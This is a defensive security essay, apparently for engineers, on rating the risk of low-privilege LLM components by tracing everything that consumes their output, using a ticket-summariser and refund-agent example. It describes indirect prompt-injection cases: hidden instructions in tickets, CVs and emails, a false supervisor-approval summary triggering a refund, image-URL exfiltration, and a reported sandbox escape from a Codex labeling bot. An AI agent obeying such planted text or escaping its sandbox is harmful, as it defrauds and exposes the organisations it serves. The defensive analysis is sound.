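# Rating the risk of a low-privilege AI component by who uses its output

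## What a low-privilege component is and how its risk can be rated

Many applications use a language model as a component, a part of a larger system that does one fixed job, such as summarising support tickets or sorting email. A component's privilege, or permissions, is what it can itself read, change or send through the tools, credentials and accounts its developers gave it. A low-privilege component has no tools, or only minor ones such as posting a comment, and holds no valuable secrets. When a security team has to decide which of its many components to worry about, permissions are the obvious thing to look at, and a component that can only write text ranks near the bottom.

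But some other system or person always uses the component's text. A search engine may index it, an agent (a model that acts through tools) may read it before moving money, or a person may base a decision on it. If an attacker controls what the component writes, the harm depends on those uses at least as much as on the component itself.

### How outside text gets into a prompt

A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a component that summarises support tickets, the developer writes the fixed part of the prompt once, such as "Summarise this ticket in three sentences for the support team". When a ticket arrives, the application adds the customer's text below this instruction and sends both to the model. A customer with no account on any internal system can therefore put text in the same prompt as the developer's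 instruction.

Nothing inside a language model separates instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with databases, where attackers long slipped commands into web forms. Parameterised queries properly fix the database problem by passing the user's input in a separate slot, so the engine can never run it as a command. A language model has no such slot, because all it does is predict the next token. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve their CV for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user or developer.

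*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and showed it working on real products. The Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser could read whatever page the user had open, and it followed instructions hidden from the user on that page. One threat the paper lists is that an attacker can make a model write wrong summaries of documents or emails, in the same confident tone as correct ones.

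Developers use special markers to divide a chat model's prompt into roles (the developer's instructions, the user, the model's own reasoning, the output of tools), and they train the model to give some roles more weight than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five roles and trained a simple classifier to read the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put an entire conversation about gardening inside user markers. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the classifier still scored the passages that sounded like the model's reasoning at 85% for reasoning and 2% for user text.

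The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This suggests that a command buried in a ticket works because it sounds like it came from a user, however it is labeled. Labels still help, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers them useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary.

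Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a model never runs a tool itself. The developer lists the available operations, the model writes a structured request for one of them, and ordinary code carries out the request and returns the result. Summarising needs no tools, but a component without tools differs less from one with them than it appears to, since both only produce text and other code does the acting. The same documentation advises developers who extract a decision from a model's prose to make that decision a tool call instead. The advice is about tidy engineering, but it also matters for security, because a program that scans summaries for the words "refund approved" and then pays has in effect given the summariser a refund tool that no list of its permissions will show.

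### The ticket summariser

In an invented but ordinary example, a company's ticket summariser receives one support ticket at a time and returns a short summary. It has no tools or credentials, keeps nothing between tickets, and has access only to the current ticket's data. Its summaries go to four consumers. A consumer is any program, data store, agent or person that uses a component's output.

| Consumer | What happens to the summary | What becomes possible that the summariser cannot do |
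|---|---|---|
| Search index | The index stores it for later searches | The text turns up in front of any colleague or program that searches |
| Assistant's memory | A staff assistant keeps it as background knowledge | It colours answers about other customers, weeks later |
| Refund agent | The agent reads it when deciding on a refund | Money leaves the company |
| Human supervisor | The supervisor reads it, often instead of the ticket | Someone with authority grants an exception or closes a case |

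Real systems are connected in much the same way. Willison, in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, describes companies that connect Zendesk, which handles customer email, to the issue tracker Jira, so that an outsider's message automatically becomes an internal ticket. The security firm Zenity Labs used that route to get instructions to Cursor, an AI coding tool, which then searched the company's code for secrets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* reports a similar proof of concept, in which a support engineer's AI tool processed a crafted ticket and acted on it with the engineer's internal privileges, even though the attacker never accessed the internal interface.

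Those attacks went from the ticket to the powerful agent with no summariser in between. Adding one might help if the summary drops the malicious part, but it might also make matters worse, because any malicious content that survives now reads like the company's own account of the case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which a poisoned attachment leads a complaints-intake agent to store, as a learned fact, that refunds in some category need no review, which affects every later complaint in that category. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this happens without any suspicious wording. A program that condenses outside text into a memory can make a stranger's suggestion look like the user's own history or a confirmed procedure.

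### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The habit of judging programs by their permissions comes from the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions between privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

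The ticket summariser satisfies the principle about as well as any program could. But Saltzer and Schroeder dealt mostly with direct access to information. They called this perhaps the chief defect of their treatment, since they saw no conceptual reason to handle indirect access differently.

Thirteen years later, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told the best-known story of indirect access, which he called "nearly true". It took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler (a program that translates source code) stored in the directory SYSX, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler write statistics on which language features people used to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

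The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. One user learned the name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user supplied only a file name. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence, and had no way to mark which one applied to which file. A program like this, which someone tricks into using authority they don't have themselves, is called a confused deputy. Engineers could not forbid output to other directories, because people had good reasons to send it there, and a check for the name BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. They let the compiler switch between its two authorities,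 but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it.

He also points out that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the licence. The summariser's risk can change in the same way. It goes up when the company connects a refund agent to the summaries, even though nobody has changed the summariser's code or permissions.

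In the ticket system, the refund agent is the component most likely to become a confused deputy. It holds the company's authority to pay, and a customer's words reach it through the summariser. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but David C doubts that anyone can fully fix a model, and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead.

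### Two ratings that disagree

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A program's permission covers what it may do to the things it can reach directly, while its authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. If Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies, then Bob has authority to read it without permission. Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear which of the two Saltzer and Schroeder's "privilege" should mean, and called the difference enormous. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), but the terms still confuse people. In a 2026 mailing-list exchange with Nicol and Miller, Karp explained that if you have permission to call a service that updates a database when you call it, you have the authority to make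 that update.

A component's risk can be rated by permissions, meaning the worst act its own privileges allow, or by consumers, meaning the harm its output can cause along every path. A path is a chain of consumers leading from the output to a harmful effect. Rated by permissions, the summariser is very low risk, because the worst it can do is write a bad summary. Rating by consumers also counts the path from that summary to a fraudulent refund and the path to a false policy in an assistant's memory. The size of the risk depends on the sums at stake and on the pass-on probability at each step, which is the chance that a consumer turns a compromised output into harm or passes it on.

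An analyst can trace those paths in more or less detail. Miller and Shapiro point out that looking only at the connections gives a conservative bound, which can reliably rule out a program ever causing a given effect but can otherwise show only that it might. Taking account of how the programs along the way behave gives a tighter bound. Suppose two refund agents have the same connections, but one pays whenever the summary makes the claim sound deserving, while the other pays only after ordinary code has matched the claim to a purchase. An analysis of the connections alone would not distinguish them.

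Rating a component by its permissions is easier than rating it by who uses its output. Anyone can do the first from a configuration file, while the second requires finding out what other teams have attached to the output. There is also a good argument for attributing the harm to the refund agent, since it has permission to pay, and a company that rates everything by permissions has already put it at the top of its list. That may be enough if the agent's owners know where all of its input comes from. Often they don't, and they can't tell from the agent's high rating that strangers' text reaches it through a summariser that another team has rated harmless.

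The risk of a low-privilege component depends heavily on where its output goes, as a design from the security consultancy NCC Group shows. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) proposes giving untrusted material, such as product reviews, to a separate summarising model with no access to confidential data or state-changing functions. The application's code then displays the summary directly to the user, and the more powerful model never sees it. If the developers do this properly, an attack can affect only the displayed text. If they feed the summary back to the powerful model instead, an attacker can use it to influence that model, even though the summariser's permissions are the same in both designs.

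As a first guess, rating by permissions gives the wrong answer when a consumer of the summary can do something the ticket's author cannot, and the wording of the summary can influence whether the consumer does it. Having a consumer is not enough to make the two ratings differ, because every useful component has one. If the summary went back only to the customer who wrote the ticket, the ratings would roughly agree.

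### What "compromised" covers

A component is compromised when an attacker controls some or all of what it writes. Usually an outsider does this by injecting text, but an attacker can also tamper with the model, for instance by poisoning its training data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a certain subject, and contrasts it with retrieved text that steers a clean model at run time.

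Whether an attacker injects text into a ticket or backdoors the model, the refund agent receives a false summary, so the analysis of consumers is the same. The backdoor may affect more summaries, because an injected ticket normally corrupts only its own summary, while a backdoored model can corrupt any summary that contains the trigger. However, nccdavid notes that some model file formats can execute code when a program loads them. An attacker who exploits this controls more than the model's output, so the risk then also depends heavily on the permissions of the program running the model.

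Prompt injection is far more likely than a backdoored model. Greshake and colleagues observed that it takes less skill and money than backdooring, and almost no control over the model. An attacker can target the summariser by filling in a support form. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are building tools for prompt injection.

How often the attempt succeeds depends heavily on the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that about 0.05% of direct chat attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, against an average of 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that agents processed. If every malicious ticket had an independent 3.77% chance, an attacker who sent 18 would have roughly even odds of at least one success. The chances probably aren't independent,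 since a model that resists a trick once will tend to resist it again. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 does better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Willison (2026) accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but even after 6,000 failed attempts he would still not deploy a system where one success could do irreversible damage.

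Those are frontier models, and a company may well choose a cheaper model for a routine job like summarising tickets. Mikhalev (2026), in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, tested three open models as an agent that sorts software test failures, and let a customer's note reach the agent. One of the models acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs.

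## Rules that rate a component by its permissions

Attack success rates depend on the model and on how hard the attacker tries, so a rating based on them can go out of date within months. Permissions are more stable, and a developer can read them from a configuration file. Ordinary code enforces them whatever the model writes. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that an attacker can induce an agent to leak documents if it has a tool for sending messages out, but not if it lacks one, whatever text reaches its prompt. On this view, the damage from prompt injection depends on what the developers authorised the model to do.

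The alternative is to rely on the model, or a filter around it, to recognise attacks. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes a study in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapted to each one. Attackers' originally reported success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can distinguish it, let through 28% of a fixed set of attacks and 99% of the adaptive ones. In a contest with a $20,000 prize fund, 500 human attackers beat every defence.

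An instruction in the prompt, such as "always ask before deleting", has the same weakness, because the model can ignore it. Muruaga wants to put the rule in code that every tool call must pass through. To test this without relying on the model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into the agent's run, as if the model had already been tricked. In four simulated settings, the checks outside the model cut the rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero.

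So there are good reasons to start with permissions. The difficulty is deciding whose permissions to count.

### Limits on what one agent may combine

Assessing each permission separately is not enough, even for a single agent. An agent that may read confidential documents and send email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. The two best-known rules for agents therefore restrict combinations of permissions.

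*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three things that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching private data and sending it to them. One connector for the code-hosting site GitHub supplied all three. It could read issues that anyone could file on public projects, open private projects, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it found in the private ones.

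Willison counts loading an image from a web address, and even offering a link for a user to click, as external communication. The ticket summariser may therefore be able to communicate externally even though it has no tools. If the supervisor's screen loads images from addresses in a summary, an attacker could get the summariser to write an address containing the staff's private notes on the ticket, and the supervisor's browser would send those notes to the attacker's server. This risk would not appear in the summariser's configuration, because the program that displays the summary loads the image.

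The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison calls this its one problem, since attackers can do nastier things with an agent's tools. A fraudulent refund, for example, can happen without any private data leaving the company.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more than the trifecta. It draws on both the trifecta and Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, an older rule for browser code. Under Chromium's rule, code should combine no more than two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Browser programmers can rewrite risky code in a language that rules out memory-corruption bugs, but agent developers have no comparable rewrite for a language model. By Chromium's standard, a model that reads strangers' text arguably already has untrustworthy inputs and the equivalent of an unsafe language, so it should run with low privilege.

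Meta replaces the programming language with a property that suits agents. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (by writing or deleting something, say) or communicate externally.

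An agent that needs all three without starting a new session, which Meta describes as a fresh context window, should not act autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable validation.

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that manages an inbox. A spam email contains instructions to gather the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker using Email-Bot's email tool. The attack works because Email-Bot has all three properties. Its developers can remove A by letting it process only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. They can remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. Or they can restrict C, so that it writes only to trusted recipients or sends a draft only after a person has checked it. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, it might browse the web with A and C, then permanently lose its ability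 to communicate before it opens any internal system.

Willison liked the rule a lot, partly because it covers harms from "changing state", which his trifecta omits. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", when an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do damage even without private data. He admitted that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

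Meta's article had already conceded part of the point. The rule is meant to prevent the highest-impact consequences of prompt injection. Meta warns that it is not enough to protect against excessive privileges, an agent's own mistakes, or less serious effects of injection, such as misinformation in a response. The rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

Ayzenberg's reply preserves the rule, but a developer still has to work out which systems are sensitive. A search index that seems harmless to write to becomes a sensitive system once the refund agent starts searching it, and the developer can't learn that from the permissions of the component that writes to it.

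Treating misinformation as a lesser outcome makes sense for a chatbot whose reader has little at stake. An attacker can only make the ticket summariser produce a false response, but the refund agent may pay out because of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports, however, that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, moved misinformation from ninth place to seventh in its 2026 list for language-model applications. OWASP noted that misinformation is one of the top threats by recorded incidents, and defines it partly as being credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action.

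The limit to one session is a bigger gap, because the summariser and the refund agent run in separate sessions. The summariser reads a stranger's ticket and returns text, so it has A and little else. The refund agent has B and C, and whether it also has A depends on whether its owners regard an internal summary as untrustworthy. Another of Meta's examples is a coding agent with access to production systems, whose developers filter everything it reads by who wrote it. A team that did this carefully for the refund agent would trace the summary back to the customer, find all three properties and add supervision. But if the team recorded the summariser as the author, it would find only two and approve the agent to run unsupervised.

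Saved memory causes similar trouble. A new session starts with an empty context, but loading a note from last week brings back text from the earlier session. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of notes on a security weblog, mbgsec asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, guesses that it doesn't, and adds that including it would be crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. Muruaga's scheme has the same gap because it explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot operate across sessions.

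### Assuming the attacker holds the tools

In the National Cyber Security Centre's advice, David C writes that when a system calls tools or APIs based on a model's output, the impact of prompt injection becomes the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to them. A security team can apply this without counting properties or estimating how susceptible the model is to prompt injection. For the refund agent, the team asks what a thief could do with the payment system's key. Enforcing a limit of $200 per refund in code reduces the possible damage, but asking the model in its prompt to be careful doesn't.

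His wording refers to what the system does with the output, so if an ordinary program scans the summaries for "refund approved" and then makes the payment, that payment is part of the summariser's impact. But the test doesn't cover cases where the output goes to a person and no tool is involved. In his example of the CV with hidden text, the candidate wants an interview, and direct access to the scoring model's tools wouldn't help because the model may have none.

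David C also recommends a principle from an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Once a model has read text from an outsider, it should keep only the privileges the outsider has. For example, an agent that reads email from strangers should get only the tools its owner would give a stranger. By natural extension, a model whose prompt mixes text from several people should keep only the privileges they all have.

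The principle requires no change to the summariser, which has no privileges to lose. The refund agent keeps its power to pay if the company treats the summary as the summariser's words, but may only file a refund request, not grant one, if the company treats it as the customer's. The second reading must be right, because a customer gains no authority when a model rewords their ticket. The company therefore has to track where text came from through every rewrite. In a business where customers' words end up in most internal documents, strict use of the principle would leave many useful agents with almost no privileges.

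OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* considers the same worst case from the side of the component that acts. It describes a vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. The usual causes are excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. In OWASP's example, an assistant only needs to summarise incoming mail, but its plugin can also send mail, and a malicious email makes the model forward sensitive messages. The developer could stop the attack by choosing a plugin that can only read mail, giving the plugin a read-only login, or making the user press "send" on every draft. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list.

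"Excessive" here means more than the job needs. The summariser has no agency, so it cannot have too much. The refund agent needs its payment tool to pay refunds, so a reviewer could object only to its autonomy. OWASP does list a malicious or compromised peer agent among the triggers, but it puts insufficient scrutiny of a model's output under a separate heading, Improper Output Handling. A company that assigns the two headings to different reviewers could easily pass both components without examining how the refund agent uses the summary.

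Two pieces of OWASP's advice address that handover. The 2025 text tells developers to have downstream systems authorise every request in the context of the specific user, instead of letting a model decide what is allowed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition advises teams to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict both what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. The restriction on outputs concerns whatever uses them, so a list of the model's own permissions cannot show whether a team has met it.

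### When the two ratings agree

If we compare only the worst outcomes and ignore their probability, the rating by permissions is *P*, the worst harm the component's own privileges allow. The rating by consumers is the largest of *P* and all the *H*(*c*), where *H*(*c*) is the worst harm an attacker can cause through consumer *c* by choosing the component's text, including harm further along the path. The two ratings are equal exactly when no *H*(*c*) is larger than *P*.

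The ratings can agree when *P* is already very large. If a component can delete the company's databases, its consumers will seldom add anything worse. For a low-privilege component, *P* is close to zero, so the ratings agree only if every *H*(*c*) is also close to zero.

A consumer of a component's output adds harm only if it has the power to cause harm and the output can influence what it does. Rating a low-privilege component by its permissions therefore gives the same result as rating it by who uses its output when every consumer either cannot act harmfully on the output or checks whether an action is authorized without relying on the output.

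A search index only stores text, but it fails the condition if it passes that text to an agent that can pay. A check is independent only if it relies on facts that the output cannot alter, such as a purchase record. A second model's reading of the same summary is not an independent check, nor is a "supervisor approved" field that the summariser filled in. The check must also cover the customer's authority. If the payment system checks only whether the refund agent may pay, every request from the agent will pass, and the agent becomes a confused deputy.

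Even a good check leaves some harm possible. Muruaga acknowledges that authorization limits which actions an agent can take and combine but doesn't ensure that a permitted action is the right one. If company policy allows either a repair or a full refund, a false summary can still lead to the wrong choice. *H*(*c*) is then the harm from the worst mistake the check allows.

To compare two versions of the refund agent, suppose a customer who bought a $30 lamp hides an instruction in a ticket, and the resulting summary reads, "A supervisor has approved a goodwill refund of $900."

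In the first version, the agent proposes an amount, and ordinary code looks up the order and refunds no more than its price to the original card. The customer gets at most $30, perhaps undeservedly. In the second version, the code checks only that the agent may issue refunds and that the amount is below $1,000. If the agent acts on the summary, the customer gets $900, and a request for just under $1,000 could also have gone through. The summariser can't pay anyone in either version, so its rating by permissions stays the same, but its rating by consumers rises from about $30 a ticket to about $1,000 because another team wrote a weaker check.

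Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a general result with a similarly simple pair of agents. One kind, α, sends its partner a fixed number and stops. The other, β, runs a dangerous program if it receives its own secret number, and otherwise stops. Each agent is safe alone, since α never runs anything and β receives no number. Together, an α and a β are unsafe exactly when α's number matches β's secret number.

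It follows that no list of approved agents can contain both members of a pair exactly when the pair is safe. Call the agents with the number 1 α₁ and β₁, and those with the number 2 α₂ and β₂. Pairing α₁ with β₂ is safe, and so is pairing α₂ with β₁, so all four agents would have to be on the list. But then the list would include both α₁ and β₁, which together run the dangerous program.

The proof is a stronger objection to testing agents one at a time than to reading their permissions. An audit of β's permissions would show that it can run the dangerous program, just as an audit of the refund agent shows that it can pay. The audit would miss α, which supplies the number but has no dangerous permission.

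A company could keep a more cautious list that approves only agents that can never request the dangerous program. No pair of approved agents would ever request it, but the list would also rule out harmless pairs such as α₁ and β₂. For the ticket system, the equivalent would be a ban on any agent that can issue refunds. A company that wants automatic refunds has to judge its components together, which requires knowing which of them read each other's output.

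## Mapping everything that uses the output

An analyst can find out which parts of the ticket system depend on the summariser by mapping where its output goes.

The analyst draws this map assuming that an attacker already controls the output, which avoids an argument about how well the model resists injection. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a conference talk by two members of NVIDIA's AI red team, makes the same assumption its first principle.

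### What the component can emit

The form of the output limits what an attacker can do with it, so the analyst records that first.

| Form of output | What an attacker can choose | What might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label, such as "urgent" | One item from a list | A queue, or a rule that decides who handles the case |
| Score | A number within a range | Code that compares it with a threshold |
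| Free text | Any claim or instruction | An agent, a memory, a search index, a person |
| Link or image address | Where a browser goes, and what data it takes there | A chat window, an email program, a link preview |
| File or code | What another program loads or runs | A build job, a cache, a colleague's machine |

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer scale for how much of an input survives a model call. From most to least, the model copies the exact words, paraphrases them, compresses their meaning, keeps only a signal such as a score, or keeps nothing. The paper combines this scale with three forms of output (natural language, structured data and executable code). Its labels were built from 8,119 input-output pairs, using prompts from real Python applications.

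They needed such a scale because the usual tools for following data through a program, such as CodeQL and Semgrep, treat a model's reply as opaque and never mark it as a source of untrusted data. Marking every reply as suspect raises too many false alarms. On a combined measure of false alarms and missed flows, where 100% is perfect, this approach scored 47.5% and the new labels scored 81.7%. A company that maps its ticket system with one of the standard tools may therefore get a map that doesn't show where the customer's words go after the summariser.

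The labels describe what models do with ordinary inputs, but a compromised component may behave differently. For example, a model asked for three sentences can still put a web address in one of them. The record should list any output the surrounding code would let through, even if the model is unlikely to write it normally.

A component's job description can differ greatly from the real list of what uses its output. In the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a bot read newly opened issues (bug reports and requests, which anyone can file) and suggested labels for them. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, report that an injected instruction got their code running inside the bot's sandbox. They escaped from the sandbox and eventually gained control over the pipeline that publishes Codex. A map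 that recorded the bot's output as "a label" would have shown one harmless step and missed the path to that pipeline.

The output's form can also change from one step to the next, so the analyst has to record it again at each step. Xu and colleagues point out that no code path can execute an attacker's command if a model writes it as a sentence of prose. That is right for a program that runs only tool calls, but the refund agent in the ticket system reads the prose and then writes its own tool call.

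The analyst should also record which account the output appears under. The summariser has no credentials, so the helpdesk application saves each summary under the helpdesk account. Any program that trusts that account will also trust text that a customer has influenced. A program that ignores messages from strangers may well act on the same words when the company's own bot posts them, and a colleague may too.

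### Following the output to an end

Next, the analyst lists everything that uses the component's output directly. For each of these consumers, the analyst identifies its outputs and what uses them, and continues until every path reaches either a harmful effect or an independent check. This is a reachability search on a graph where each point is a consumer and each arrow leads from one consumer to another that can use its output.

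```
to_visit = [the component's output]
visited  = {}
arrows   = []
ends     = []

while to_visit is not empty:
    x = take the first item from to_visit
    if x is in visited: skip it
    add x to visited
    for each y that can use what x emits:
        add "x → y" to arrows, with the form and the account
        if y is a harmful effect:
            add y to ends
        else if an independent check guards y:
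            add y to ends, with the worst act the check allows
        else:
            add y to to_visit
```

For the ticket summariser, the first round identifies the search index, the assistant's memory, the refund agent and the supervisor's screen. The second round might show that the refund agent also searches the index for similar cases before it decides. The memory feeds the assistant's answers to staff. Thescreen's output goes to the supervisor and to the browser that loads any images. The refund agent sends requests to the payment system and writes a note on the case, which goes back into the index.

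The map now has two arrows into the refund agent. If the company disconnected the summaries from the agent, a customer's words could still reach it through the index, a path that a list of direct consumers would not have shown.

The search ends at the payment request. If ordinary code looks up the order and refunds no more than its price, the analyst records that amount and stops there. The search continues past the note on the case, because the note can mislead whatever reads the index next. This path leads back to a point already on the map, but the search doesn't loop because it visits each point only once. If a consumer receives a label by one route and free text by another, counting it as two points is safer, since an attacker can do much more with the text.

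People tend to stop tracing the output too early. They stop at a database that "only stores text", at the boundary of the team's own system, or at a person who reviews the result, even though something further along may still act on the output. Tracing can end at a check only if the check is independent of the output and covers the customer's authority as well as the agent's.

Lynch and Harang sort AI applications by how hard their data flows are to trace. The simplest agents make calls in a fixed sequence, so developers know the whole flow in advance. The next kind branches, but developers can still trace every route. Once an agent can loop, the number of paths grows exponentially. Recording the arrows between components and their direct consumers, instead of complete paths, keeps the work manageable. If a component's output passes through ten stages of two consumers each, and the component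 and every consumer feed both consumers in the next stage, there are 1,024 paths but 38 arrows.

If nobody knows who reads the summaries, the company can list everything that can pay, publish, delete or send, and check what each one reads. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) describes a similar search through the code of 11 agents that load skills, which are files of instructions for particular tasks. The researchers started from calls that could do damage, traced the callers backwards and found 1,566 possible paths. They then had to run tests to find out which of these an attacker could use, because a path through the code shows only that an attack might be possible. The framework in *AgentLens* (2026) searches forwards, from outside entry points to security-critical operations, and also considers whether an attacker could satisfy or bypass the guardrails on the way.

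Records of real runs can add arrows to the map that the design documents leave out. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) traces each value in a tool call to the user's prompt or the earlier calls that supplied it. It treats a value of unknown origin as hostile, which is a sensible default for the map too. It also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row fed into a value, and treats two or more as the sign of a laundered injection. Records cover only the routes that those runs took, so they can't rule out any arrow.

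### Sources and sinks

Security engineers call the two ends of such a search the source and the sink. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explains how the company applies this idea to ChatGPT. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, such as a web page or an email. The attacker also needs a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool.

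OpenAI adopted this approach partly because attacks have come to resemble social engineering, with plausible stories replacing crude commands. In one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email disguised as a follow-up to a restructuring meeting asked the reader's AI assistant to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in 50% of tests that used one particular user request. Filters that classify inputs as malicious or normal usually miss such emails, because catching them requires detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

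This applies to the ticket system because the summary that misleads the refund agent may contain no instruction, only a false statement such as "A supervisor has approved a goodwill refund." OpenAI compares an AI agent to a human customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead that worker, so it uses other systems to limit the refunds.

OpenAI's example of a control at the sink is Safe Url. It detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission. It can do this without determining whether an injection took place.

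Source-sink analysis can miss the danger if the analyst applies it to one component at a time, just as Meta's Rule of Two can. The summariser has a source but no sink, and the refund agent may seem to have a sink but no source. The analyst finds the complete pair only by tracing the ticket through both components.

Lynch and Harang describe much the same thing as a "universal antipattern", a recurring bad design with three steps:

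1. Untrusted input enters a system.
2. Something that an attacker can manipulate, such as a language model, parses or alters the input.
3. The system passes the result to a tool or plugin, which acts on it.

One agent does not have to perform all three steps of the pattern. The helpdesk receives the ticket, the summariser alters it and the refund agent's payment tool acts on it, and a different team may own each of them. Another of Lynch and Harang's principles is "Once tainted, always untrusted", so rewriting a customer's text does not make it safe.

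They also advise developers to accept the risk of misinformation while using citations and user education to reduce it, and to look for most of the remaining risk in tools. But false text and tool risk can be on the same path in a map of what uses the output.

### Why separate reviews miss the path

A reviewer examining one component normally checks whether it does anything it shouldn't be allowed to do, but every component in an attack can pass that check. Schneider's *Every Component Passed Review* describes a customer-service system with four agents. A triage agent talks to customers, a knowledge agent looks up documents and past tickets, a transaction agent changes accounts and moves money, and a supervisor agent handles approvals and keeps the audit log.

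In Schneider's scenario, a customer hides an instruction in a ticket. The triage agent passes the altered context to the other agents through the normal channels, and the transaction agent makes an unauthorised change to an account. The supervisor agent logs the change as legitimate because every agent followed the communication protocol. Schneider calls the link between the most exposed agent and the most privileged one a trust bridge. His rule is to trust an agent's messages no more than the least trustworthy input that agent receives.

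This scenario is invented, but it shows why adding more reviews of the same kind wouldn't help. The triage agent's reviewer finds that it can't move money, and the transaction agent's reviewer finds that only colleagues can instruct it, but nobody is assigned to review the connection between the two agents.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) analyses a larger combination, in which someone plants a dormant rule in a popular add-on or a shared memory, a later message activates it, and agents across an organisation use their own authority to destroy data and backups. No single component would be catastrophic on its own. Researchers had demonstrated the individual mechanisms, but Matsuoka found no public case of the whole attack up to 5 August 2026.

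Matsuoka grades the evidence for each link separately and doesn't assume that a chain is proven because each of its links is. An analyst can do the same on a map by noting beside each arrow whether somebody has demonstrated the link, the system's owner has confirmed it, or it is only a guess. Otherwise, a map of possible links can look like a record of actual attacks.

### Consumers that people forget

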